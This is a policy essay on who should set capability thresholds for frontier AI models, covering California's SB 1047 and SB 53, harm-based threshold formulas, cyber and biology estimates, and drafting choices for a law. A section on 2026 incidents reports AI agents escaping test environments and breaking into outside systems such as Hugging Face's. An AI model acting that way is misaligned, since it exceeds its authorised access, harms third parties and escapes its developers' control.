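In his message, Newsom expressed a similar worry about innovation, but that doesn't prove lobbying changed his mind, since he may have agreed with the companies anyway. He had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month before. A year later he signed SB 53, which the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress had opposed in draft.

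The evidence that a developer influenced SB 53 is firmer for one detail, the revenue threshold. When the committee proposed limiting the law to companies with more than $100 million in revenue, it cited a transparency framework that Anthropic had published that month. The legislature later raised the figure to $500 million.

Competition with other countries seems to have mattered more in Washington than in California. Newsom's message doesn't mention China. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder an industry he considers critical to global competition, and has encouraged companies to police themselves. Bommasani and colleagues considered competitiveness too, but argued that a serious safety failure could damage the credibility of American AI abroad.

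Officials have also tried to avoid anything that resembles a licence. The Assembly committee insisted in 2024 that SB 1047 did not create a "state-sponsored licensing regime", and Trump's executive order of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing. An official threshold with a power to withhold models would work much like a licence for the most capable ones. That resemblance probably discouraged legislators from proposing one, although this is an inference from what they have said about licensing in general.

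The threat of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, may have had the same effect. In July 2025, while California was working on SB 53, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. By December 2026, according to AP, members of Congress had not agreed on whether federal restrictions should override the states' rules.

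A state that set its own threshold would strengthen the case for federal preemption, because a developer can use one framework in every state but might have to meet a different official threshold in each. However, Bommasani and colleagues note that weak federal tobacco rules overrode stronger state action.

### The case for leaving thresholds to developers

The argument for the present arrangement has three premises:

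1. Developers know the most about what their models can do.
2. AI changes so quickly that an official threshold would soon be out of date.
3. An official threshold in the wrong place would either block useful models or make dangerous ones look safe.

Developers generally know more about their models than anyone else. They watch a model as it trains, can run more tests than others can, and have access to models that outsiders never see. But a threshold also depends on how much danger is acceptable, and knowing how often a model can break into a test network gives a developer no special authority on how much risk other people should bear.

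Governments also know things that developers don't, such as which kinds of attack most worry their intelligence agencies. SB 1047's board would have included experts on weapons of mass destruction and critical infrastructure security. A regulator can require developers to share what they know without letting them set the threshold. The European Commission, for example, can demand access to a model. A regulator with this power needs staff who understand what developers hand over.

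The history of compute thresholds supports the second premise. Around the time of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding. It would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047 because OpenAI had used too little compute to train it.

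A threshold based on a dangerous capability should last longer. A model that can guide a novice through making a virus is dangerous however its developer trained it. Regulators would still have to replace tests that had become too easy for newer models, and might relax a threshold if society's defences improved. A legislature could write the capability into the statute and let an agency revise the test and the passing score, much as SB 1047 provided for yearly updates to its compute thresholds.

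Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that government has enough technical expertise for this kind of work. The concern is serious but may be manageable, because they estimate that only five to ten American companies develop frontier systems. Developers can revise their thresholds faster than an agency could. This helps when the technology changes, but it also lets them loosen a threshold when a competitor gets ahead.

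The third premise is that a regulator's mistake in setting a threshold would affect the whole industry, whereas a developer that made the same mistake wouldn't bind other companies. If a regulator restricted too many models, security firms could lose tools that help them fix software flaws before criminals find them. If it restricted too few, a developer could release a dangerous model and reassure customers that it had passed the official test.

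Differing thresholds give the public little protection against misuse. Suppose five developers have equally capable models and restrict access at three, four, five, six and eight successes in ten attempts on the same hacking test. If each model succeeds seven times, four companies restrict access, but a criminal can still use the fifth company's model.

An official minimum would close that gap and still let cautious developers be stricter. A wrong minimum could also do less damage if it triggered only a moderate duty. Limiting a model to vetted customers, for example, sacrifices much less of its value than banning the model.

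Even if all three premises were true, the argument would still depend on developers using their knowledge and freedom to protect the public. Supporters of an official threshold dispute that developers do this.

### The case for a regulator's threshold

Developers have a conflict of interest because a strict threshold can delay a product or reduce its sales. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies warned in an open letter that their employers had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The Assembly committee quoted this letter at the start of its analysis of SB 1047.

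The companies can point out that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed a training run, which presumably cost them money. Some commenters on a draft of the California report also objected to the comparison with tobacco, because AI companies voluntarily publish safety reports and frameworks.

Regulators also have their own interests. A government may want its country's companies to lead the world. The NSA, whose director sets the federal cyber threshold, also breaks into foreign networks. But a regulator usually has to explain its decisions and defend them in court, while a company's managers can choose a threshold in private. The NSA's threshold lacks this advantage because it is classified.

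Competition adds to the conflict of interest, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their rules with competitors in mind. A common threshold would let each company hold back a dangerous model without losing business to a domestic rival that released a similar one.

Opponents can reply that a national threshold would give foreign developers the advantage, and they are partly right. A country can apply its rules to foreign companies that sell there, as the EU does, but it cannot stop people from downloading an open model published abroad. Still, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart in capability, so a national threshold would relieve much of the competitive pressure they now put on each other.

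The public also bears most of the harm if a developer gets its threshold wrong. In a hypothetical case, a company worth $100 billion expects to earn $2 billion from a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, five times the profit. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. Releasing the model is therefore profitable for the company, while everyone else bears at least $9 billion of the expected damage.

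The best reply is that the public also loses when a regulator is too cautious. People blame a drug regulator for approving a harmful medicine, but patients who would have benefited from a delayed one often never find out. An AI regulator would probably lean towards caution for the same reason. That bias is easier to accept for models that could help someone kill thousands of people than for models that might increase ordinary fraud. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, which suggests many would accept some delay.

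### What the 2026 break-ins show

AI agents broke into outside systems during 2026, including those of Hugging Face. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, cites models' unauthorised access to external databases as one sign that previously hypothetical dangers have become serious concerns. The incidents show that outsiders bear the harm, because Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models. They also weaken the claim that developers know enough to manage the risk alone, since OpenAI and Anthropic evidently misjudged either what their models would do or how well the test environments would contain them.

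The incidents are much weaker evidence about where a threshold should be. The models escaped during testing, so a threshold that restricted only release would not have prevented the break-ins. A threshold that required tighter containment during development might have helped, but only if the developer already knew the model had crossed it. Developers usually learn this from the same kind of test in which the break-ins occurred. Requiring secure test environments for every frontier model, whatever its measured capabilities, would address this problem more directly.

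### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on rules that cover a company's activities as a whole. Their law would apply to any company that spent more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. It could cover how the company tests models, protects secret algorithms, or guards against sabotage by its own staff. US law already regulates banks and insurers partly in this way, because their products change quickly.

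A spending threshold would have covered o1-mini because it would have covered OpenAI. The three state laws already partly take this approach with their revenue test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan were sceptical of laws that apply only once a model has a named dangerous property. They argued in July 2025 that the nature of these properties was still "murky and contested", and that regulation should first help the public find out which ones matter. Dangerous properties are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. This is still a good objection for automated AI research, but it is weaker for hacking, because British government tests have since shown that some models are clearly capable of taking over a simulated network.

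Someone would still have to decide when a covered company must restrict a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a company-based law could include requirements about models' properties, so a legislature could combine the two approaches, using spending to select the companies and a capability threshold to determine what they must do with a particular model. This would still leave out a small firm that cheaply imitated a larger company's model. Ball went on to work at the White House's science office and later joined OpenAI, which such a law would cover.

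### Private verification bodies

Private specialists could supply expertise that governments lack. From 2028, the June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required developers to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final version required only an annual audit. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their behaviour harder to explain.

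Verification bodies could also develop and compare different tests, and replace an outdated one faster than a government agency could. But if each body chose its own threshold, developers could hire the most lenient body. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and many securities with top ratings later failed.

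Illinois bars a developer from making an auditor's fee depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to favor the developer, but an auditor may still do so to keep the company's business the following year. If the state set the threshold and assigned auditors, developers would have much less opportunity to seek out a lenient auditor. Private bodies would then be applying a public capability threshold, so they are better seen as a way to administer such a threshold than as a substitute for one.

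### Liability

Another option is to let developers choose their thresholds and hold them liable if they choose badly. SB 1047 would have done this in part. The attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care, and sought damages or an injunction. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

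A legislature that relies on liability doesn't have to predict which capabilities will prove dangerous, but courts still need a standard of care. Under SB 1047, courts would have considered, among other things, how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. If the whole industry had been careless, this comparison would have made a careless developer look reasonable.

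Liability works best when the damage is limited and easy to trace. If an AI agent damages a company's servers, the company may be able to identify the developer and estimate its own losses. After a pandemic, investigators might never establish whether a model had helped cause it. Even if they did, the damage could be many times what the developer was worth, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter the developer too little.

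Lawsuits also tend to come late. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, infected 5–10% of the computers on the internet within a day. A court convicted him, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the security weaknesses he exploited remained. Tobacco companies reached their main settlement with the states in 1998, more than 40 years after strong evidence had linked smoking to lung cancer.

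Compulsory insurance could make developers pay for some of the risk in advance, because insurers would charge more for dangerous models. To set their prices, though, insurers would need to know what a model could do, and would probably rely on many of the same tests as a regulator.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

AP reports that many AI leaders said in autumn 2026 that governments could play a crucial role in supervising AI development. It remained unclear how much oversight their companies would accept.

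OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants industry-wide capability thresholds. Anthropic's draft federal bill would instead let a judge halt a model that posed a foreseeable risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's proposal is closer to a capability threshold, because a company's duties would depend on what its model can do. Under Anthropic's bill, a developer could not tell from a test score whether its model was at risk of a court order.

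Both companies have a commercial interest in these proposals. They already do much of the testing that new rules would require, while smaller competitors might struggle to afford it. They also have a legitimate reason to want common rules, since each says that holding back alone puts it at a disadvantage. Legislators who adopt OpenAI's idea would need to decide who sets the thresholds. If the companies set them jointly, every developer would face the same thresholds, but no public authority would have chosen them.

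## Deriving a threshold from a tolerated level of harm

A public authority that took over setting thresholds would need a way to choose them. Koessler and colleagues propose that society decide how much harm it will tolerate, that analysts estimate how much harm models of different capability would cause, and that the threshold be set at the capability level where estimated harm reaches the tolerated limit. A legislature using this method would have to state what its threshold is meant to prevent, but there is too little data to apply the method with confidence. The most detailed attempt so far, from July 2026, produced a cyber estimate based on assumptions, but no usable figure for biology.

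### From a limit on harm to a level of capability

A regulator first states the limit on tolerated harm as a likelihood and severity over some period. Analysts then build a risk model of how a capability could lead to that harm. For example, an AI model that gives good instructions for acquiring a biological weapon makes an attack more likely, and an attack could cause deaths and economic damage. Finally, the analysts find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards.

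US nuclear regulators already do something similar. They use overall safety goals to set general requirements for power plants, so operators follow concrete rules and don't have to argue about the goals.

A common limit lets a regulator treat different dangers consistently. If a legislature set its cyber and biology thresholds separately, it might unknowingly accept far more expected harm from one than from the other. The regulator would also set the limit in advance, as companies do with their tiers under the EU's code of practice. Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of criteria at the planning stage of risk management, before anyone analyses a particular risk.

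Koessler and colleagues would not apply the result mechanically. A regulator might keep a threshold that seemed too lax under the risk model if the capability had large benefits or the estimate was poor.

### What other industries tolerate

| Field | Limit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | 1 in a billion | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing, per flight-hour |
| British nuclear power | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Death of a member of the public, per plant-year |
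| US rocket launches | 1 in 10,000 | Debris, toxic release and blast combined, per launch |
| Dutch nuclear power | 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100, 1 in a billion for 1,000 | Deaths from an accident, per year |

The aviation and British nuclear limits use different units, so the aviation limit may not be as much stricter as it looks. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year could have one such failure every 20 years and stay within the aviation limit.

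A risk between the two British figures is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. The operator must generally keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. An AI law could likewise set one capability threshold that triggers safeguards and a higher one that rules out release.

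Copying the numbers would be harder. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. That is sensible for people who live near a factory, but an AI model could endanger people everywhere. If everyone in the world faced that risk, about 8,000 people would die from it in an average year.

Limits on accidents that kill many people at once would fit AI better, but countries disagree about them. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the tolerated probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also treats enforcement differently for these accidents than for individual risk. Under its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, HSE does not enforce risk reduction where the only concern is harm to society as a whole. It asks operators to adopt affordable measures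 voluntarily.

Few regulators have derived their limits from a systematic comparison of costs and benefits. Maritime regulators tried to by calculating how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific advance.

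The period over which harm is counted also matters. A limit on harm over the next 12 months would fit a company's planning cycle but would miss harm from a weapon that took three years to build.

### The formula for added harm

Anterola and colleagues turned the general method into a calculation. For one route of attack, such as ransomware against small companies, the expected harm in a year is:

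H = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between H with AI and H without it, summed over all the routes:

Added harm = Σ (H with AI − H without AI)

The final step is to multiply by a number that reflects how widely the developer releases the model. This release multiplier is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public interface. It is lower if the developer restricts access and can be higher if the developer publishes the weights.

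The following figures are invented. Without AI, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the expected harm is $200 million a year. With AI, they make 15,000 attempts and 3% succeed, which raises the expected harm to $450 million, so the model adds $250 million. If the developer sells access only to vetted customers and the release multiplier is 0.2, the added harm falls to $50 million.

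If the legislature tolerates $100 million of added harm a year, the developer may sell the model to vetted customers but may not release it publicly. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Public release | Vetted customers only |
|---|---|---|
| None | $250 million, over | $50 million, within |
| 30,000 attempts with AI | $700 million, over | $140 million, over |
| 5% of attempts succeed with AI | $550 million, over | $110 million, over |
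| Each success costs $2.5 million | $625 million, over | $125 million, over |
| Release multiplier for vetted access is 0.5 | $250 million, over | $125 million, over |
| Rivals' models already enable 14,000 attempts at 2.8% success | $58 million, within | $12 million, within |

In the last row, public release becomes acceptable because the baseline already includes rival models, although criminals cause just as much harm in total. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do the same.

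The capability threshold is the success rate at which the added harm reaches $100 million. With vetted access and the original figures, the threshold is about 4.7%. With public release it is 2%, the rate criminals achieved without AI, because the extra 5,000 attempts would add $100 million in harm even at that rate.

A regulator can't test a model's effect on criminals' success rate, so it must convert this figure into a test score. If every 10 percentage points of success on a test network correspond to half a point of real success for criminals, a model would reach the vetted-access threshold when it took over the network in about 53% of attempts. If they correspond to a full point, the threshold would be about 27%. No one yet has the incident data to tell which conversion is right, so the threshold could be wrong even if the test were perfectly reliable.

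### The cyber estimate

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion in cyber harm a year. They compare this with the $1 billion in property damage used in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. The comparison is loose because the laws count damage from a single incident, while the estimate is a yearly total for mostly small crimes.

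The calculation starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers divided this total among ten routes, from phishing to attacks on a whole country. They chose the number of attempts, success rates and losses for each route so that the total came to $500 billion. They also chose the increases due to AI. They describe all these values as illustrative and say better evidence should replace them.

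Even with the lowest baseline, the estimated harm from public release is $13.6 billion, still above $1 billion. But using a lower baseline only scales the whole calculation down, so it doesn't test the assumptions about how much AI increases attacks.

The model's hacking ability has a fairly small effect on the total. Almost three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, email fraud, common malware and ransomware against small companies. On the same assumptions, a model that never completed the 32-step attack on a test network would still add about $49.9 billion. The calculation would therefore rule out public release of a much weaker model too, and it doesn't justify setting a threshold at the point where models begin to complete the attack.

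That is where Anterola and colleagues put their lowest threshold. They would require stronger safeguards once a model completed the attack at a rate distinguishable from zero over a fixed number of attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. They justify the threshold by noting that no model before 2026 had completed the attack, and say it would stand even if the dollar estimate changed. Completing the attack is a reasonable warning sign, but the threshold isn't derived from a tolerated level of harm.

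A single success is also enough to meet their statistical rule, which requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. A model with a true success rate of 1% would cross the threshold in about 10% of tests with ten attempts and 63% of tests with 100 attempts.

The harm estimate may be too low in one respect, because it counts only the extra attempts that AI makes possible and assumes existing attackers become no more successful. In the invented example, that assumption would lower the estimate of added harm from $250 million to $150 million. For ransomware against large companies, the estimate would rise from $12 billion to $32 billion if existing attackers also reached the higher success rate.

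The estimate may be too high in another respect, because it leaves out AI's help to defenders. If defensive AI cancelled 75% of the added harm from the more ordinary crimes, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion.

The success rate for attacks on large companies is especially doubtful. Anterola and colleagues use 60%, because Mythos Preview completed six of ten attempts, which assumes that real companies are as easy to break into as the test network. When they multiply estimated probabilities for each phase of an attack, they get 8.4%, about a seventh as high. They acknowledge the discrepancy but don't resolve it.

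The release multipliers largely determine which kinds of access look safe:

| Release | Multiplier | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted customers is a range because it depends on who is seeking access. A petty criminal would probably fail an identity check, while a foreign government could set up a convincing front company. These multipliers are the researchers' guesses too. To bring the harm below $1 billion, a developer's restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. An auditor could test a developer's vetting against such a target by measuring how often false identities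 pass and how often users get round the safeguards.

### Why biology has no number yet

For biology, Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. If an attacker must complete every stage, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each one:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

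Each probability assumes that the attacker has completed the earlier stages. Even with good advice, an attack may remain unlikely to succeed, because its overall chance is the product of these probabilities. In a simplified, invented case, an attacker has a 50% chance of making a sound plan, a 2% chance of producing the agent and a 10% chance of delivering it. The overall chance is one in 1,000. A model that guaranteed a sound plan would only double this to one in 500. A model that raised the chance of production to 20% would increase it tenfold, from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

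An attacker may also have several ways to complete a stage. If two independent production methods each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is nearly 4%, so an analyst who considered only one method would underestimate the danger.

The researchers have almost nothing to base numbers on, so they do not estimate the harm. Criminals attempt cyberattacks constantly, so analysts can compare their estimates with incident reports. But sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them or how often they succeed, so experts have to judge what a hypothetical attacker would manage.

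There is also no biological equivalent of the simulated corporate network. Anterola and colleagues could not find a test that covers the whole process, has outside validation and remains difficult for current models. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest. In them, Claude Opus 4 improved the raw scores of participants' protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. But the trials were small, outsiders cannot repeat them, and the results had no confidence intervals.

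The researchers describe what a threshold might look like but don't set one. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at the stages that are hardest for attackers, and a computer simulation would combine those estimates and their uncertainty. The threshold might be a doubling of the attackers' chance of success at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. A legislature couldn't use this yet because nobody has collected the expert estimates.

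### A speed limit for AI research

Anterola and colleagues propose that a company crosses the threshold for automated AI research when AI makes the company's progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They don't try to derive this threshold from harm, because faster progress could be dangerous in too many ways.

The researchers chose these figures to reconcile two companies' thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level refers to five times the 2024 rate of progress for "several months", while Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal rate, which the researchers apply over a year. Three months at five times the normal rate produces 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at twice the rate produces 24 months' worth. Both are 12 months more than usual.

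The test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For Mythos Preview, the researchers used Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast and Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

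The two companies' thresholds are equivalent only over those periods. A company that progressed at three times the normal rate for a year would gain 24 extra months of progress, twice what the rule is meant to allow, but would never cross a threshold of five times the normal rate. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold, but METR's plausible range for the company's acceleration went no higher than three, so a law with the proposed test probably would not have applied.

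The test also lags behind, because a new model's score shows how fast the company progressed before it had that model to help with research. The score alone wouldn't show whether progress sped up because the company had bought more chips. The researchers suggest that a regulator might reasonably respond to very fast progress whatever its cause, since defences would have less time to adapt.

### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

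Multiplying once for each route leaves out a lot, including how attackers and defenders respond to each other. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper from UC Berkeley, recommends Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity, such as the quality of AI-written phishing messages, and arrows show which quantities influence others. Analysts assign probabilities to each node, and a program updates the rest of the network when new evidence arrives.

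The Berkeley researchers use phishing as their case study. An invented fragment of such a network shows how the updating works. Experts think there is a 30% chance that a model writes phishing messages as well as a professional. If it does, 10% of recipients will fall for a message, and if it doesn't, 4% will. The expected rate is 5.8%:

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 4% = 5.8%

Testers then examine the model and conclude that it writes like a professional. Their test reaches this conclusion 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

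(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%

The expected rate rises to about 8%. If the legislature had set a limit of 7%, the test result would have put the model over it. But if the experts had started with a probability of 10% instead of 30%, the same result would have given a rate of 6%, within the limit.

A full network would have many more nodes and could combine test results, crime data and expert opinion. Analysts could also change one node at a time to find out which improvement in AI or which defence would affect the risk most. This makes the approach useful for deciding what to test and where to invest in defences.

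The network has practical weaknesses as the basis for a legal threshold. The Berkeley researchers criticise companies for treating thresholds as a strict yes or no, and would prefer to report the probability that a risk is intolerable. But a developer still has to know whether it may release a model, so the law would have to specify what probability is too high. The network also needs regular maintenance, and there is little evidence to check it against, because no data set records when AI risks became intolerable.

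### Objections to deriving thresholds this way

Critics can fairly object that the method produces false precision. The baseline alone for a figure such as $67.9 billion could be five times too high or half the true value. Companies could also exploit the uncertainty by choosing assumptions that keep their estimates low. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate separate parts of an attack, so that no one person can easily manipulate the total, and having regulators check the results.

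A regulator that picks a capability threshold without estimating the resulting harm still accepts some harm, and neither the regulator nor the public knows roughly how much. An explicit calculation at least lets opponents identify the assumption they reject. But it shouldn't decide whether a company has broken the law when reasonable people could choose inputs that reverse the result.

Rare disasters are harder to account for because they can dominate the expected harm. If a model creates a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If the chance is one in 10 million, the expected toll is one. Even after decades without an attack, no one could tell which estimate was right.

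A regulator could demand much lower probabilities for larger disasters, as the Dutch nuclear rule does. Extended to 10 million deaths, that rule would require a probability of about one in 100 quadrillion a year, and no developer could prove that its model was that safe. For such disasters, a regulator would probably do better to identify the capabilities that make an attack feasible and require strong safeguards for them, without claiming to know the probability.

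Even perfect estimates would not settle how much harm is acceptable. The Berkeley researchers call this a societal challenge rather than a statistical one. They also note that most people exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks don't choose the risk, and that public opinion can take a long time to change the behaviour of those who control the risk.

In Britain, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, elected representatives in Parliament define what the public will accept from major industrial hazards, with advice from experts and affected people. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) then regulates within that framework. HSE also consulted the public on its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which extended criteria first written for nuclear power to other industries.

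Some experts had thought that the nuclear figures were too uncertain and too hard for most people to understand, or that publishing them would only provoke objections. HSE published them anyway because it believed the public should have an accurate account of the risks. A legislature could vote on how much harm from AI to tolerate and have an agency publish the assumptions it used to turn that limit into a capability threshold. Voters could then hold politicians responsible for the limit, and experts could challenge the agency's estimates.

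## What a mandatory threshold would have to specify

Once a legislature decides how much capability is too much, it still has to write a rule that developers can follow and courts can enforce. Proposals published in 2026 specify only some of the details.

### What OpenAI's blueprint left undefined

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. Private bodies certified by CAISI would also periodically assess developers above "specified capability thresholds", but OpenAI doesn't specify the thresholds.

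The term "severe risk" has the same problem. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, that OpenAI never defines the term, although the rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on it. Suppose a company fires an engineer for warning that its model could help hackers. To win a retaliation case, the engineer might have to prove that the warning concerned a severe risk, and the court would have no definition to apply.

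Congress can't safely assume that an agency will soon supply the missing definition. Khan notes that a 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled.

OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the missing tests with the companies whose models it will test. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise, but wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and make the final decisions itself. Otherwise, companies could influence what counts as dangerous without any change to the statute.

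The blueprint also lets a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI misses the deadline, which would make the requirement weakest when CAISI was busiest. A House bill for NSA reviews has a similar provision, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead.

OpenAI presents its recommendations as guiding principles, so it can reasonably leave out some details. Those details also matter less in a scheme where the evaluator can't stop a release. But if a law could keep a product off the market, the product's developer would have good reason to dispute every undefined term.

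### The choices a drafter has to make

| Choice | Main options | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | The model alone, or the model with tools | The model alone looks weaker than it would in an attacker's hands. With tools, the result depends on which ones testers pick. |
| Capability and threat | A broad skill, or a specific act by a specific kind of attacker | A broad skill gives developers little guidance. A specific act may leave out other routes to the same harm. |
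| Test and pass mark | One fixed test, or a varied set | Developers can train for a fixed test. A varied set costs more and makes models harder to compare. |
| Baseline for uplift | A fixed year, or the tools available today | A fixed year eventually counts help that anyone can get elsewhere. A moving baseline lets the total danger grow. |
| Elicitation | A fixed budget, or the best result testers can get | A fixed budget may miss abilities. Open-ended effort makes the verdict depend on the testers' skill. |
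| Safeguards during the test | Off, or on | Off, the test gives no credit for good protection. On, it misses what a thief could do with the weights. |
| Doubtful results | The regulator must prove danger, or the developer must prove safety | The first releases some dangerous models. The second holds back some harmless ones. |
| Who tests and decides | The developer, a private body or the government | Developers have a conflict of interest, private bodies may want repeat business, and governments lack staff. |
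| What follows | Notice, security, restricted access or a halt | Light duties may not prevent harm. Heavy ones make a mistaken finding expensive. |
| Internal use | Exempt, or covered | An exemption ignores theft and escapes. Coverage slows research. |
| Revision | A new statute, or an agency rule | Statutes are slow to change. Agency rules are easier to challenge in court. |
| Appeal | The restriction stays in force, or lapses | A developer may lose sales over a mistake, or a dangerous model may spread before the court rules. |

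The choice to test models with safeguards on or off affects what kind of law the legislature is writing. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that a regulator could act when models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe, even with active safeguards. OpenAI also wants CAISI to assess the system as deployed. Those tests measure the risk that remains with safeguards on. A capability threshold needs a test with them off, but a regulator could then run a second test with them on to decide whether the developer's protections are good enough for a wider release.

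A law would also have to set a numerical limit on the computing used to elicit a capability during a test, or the tester will choose the amount. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts. One solution is to base the limit on the attacker the legislature has in mind, since a criminal gang can spend less per attempt than a foreign intelligence service.

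When a threshold measures how much a model helps people, the choice of baseline alone can decide whether the model crosses it. Suppose 5% of novices complete a laboratory task without AI, 10% with models already on the market and 12% with a new model. If the law restricts any model that doubles novices' success rate, the new model crosses the threshold when the baseline is no AI, but not when it is existing models. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use inconsistent baselines, including human performance, so a drafter can't just refer to industry practice. A cyber threshold can avoid the problem by measuring what the model does without human help.

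An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which Stelling and colleagues quote, put the burden on the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether it had done so. A law could keep that burden and have someone outside the company decide whether the company has met it.

In the 2024 survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts preferred that accredited third parties check whether a model exceeds a threshold. On a scale from −2 to 2, average agreement was 1.28 for third parties, 0.89 for state bodies and 0.79 for the companies themselves. Khan argues that private assessors make most sense when there are too many products for officials to test. With about five frontier developers in the United States, the government could test the models itself, perhaps sooner and more independently. Anthropic would begin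 with private evaluators and suggests that an agency could assign highly rated ones at random, so that companies can't pick a lenient one.

A law could have one body test models and another decide whether they cross the threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the NSA, an intelligence agency, sets the current federal threshold, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA knows more about hacking, but a civilian regulator is more used to publishing its reasons and defending them in court. The NSA could therefore supply the tests, and a civilian regulator could make the decision.

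There is less agreement on what should happen after a model crosses a threshold. Survey respondents strongly supported additional safeguards (1.23) and notifying an independent public body (1.16). Support was weaker for using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development (0.50), one of the most divisive statements in the survey. In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the campaign group ControlAI goes much further, proposing a regulator that could withdraw a developer's licence, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges.

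Anthropic's framework includes fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects a violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, it suggests allowing the agency to act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The agency would then depend on a risk assessment by the developer or an outside evaluator to identify a dangerous model. A public test with a pass mark would also limit officials' discretion, without leaving the judgment to a private party.

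### Legal limits on definitions

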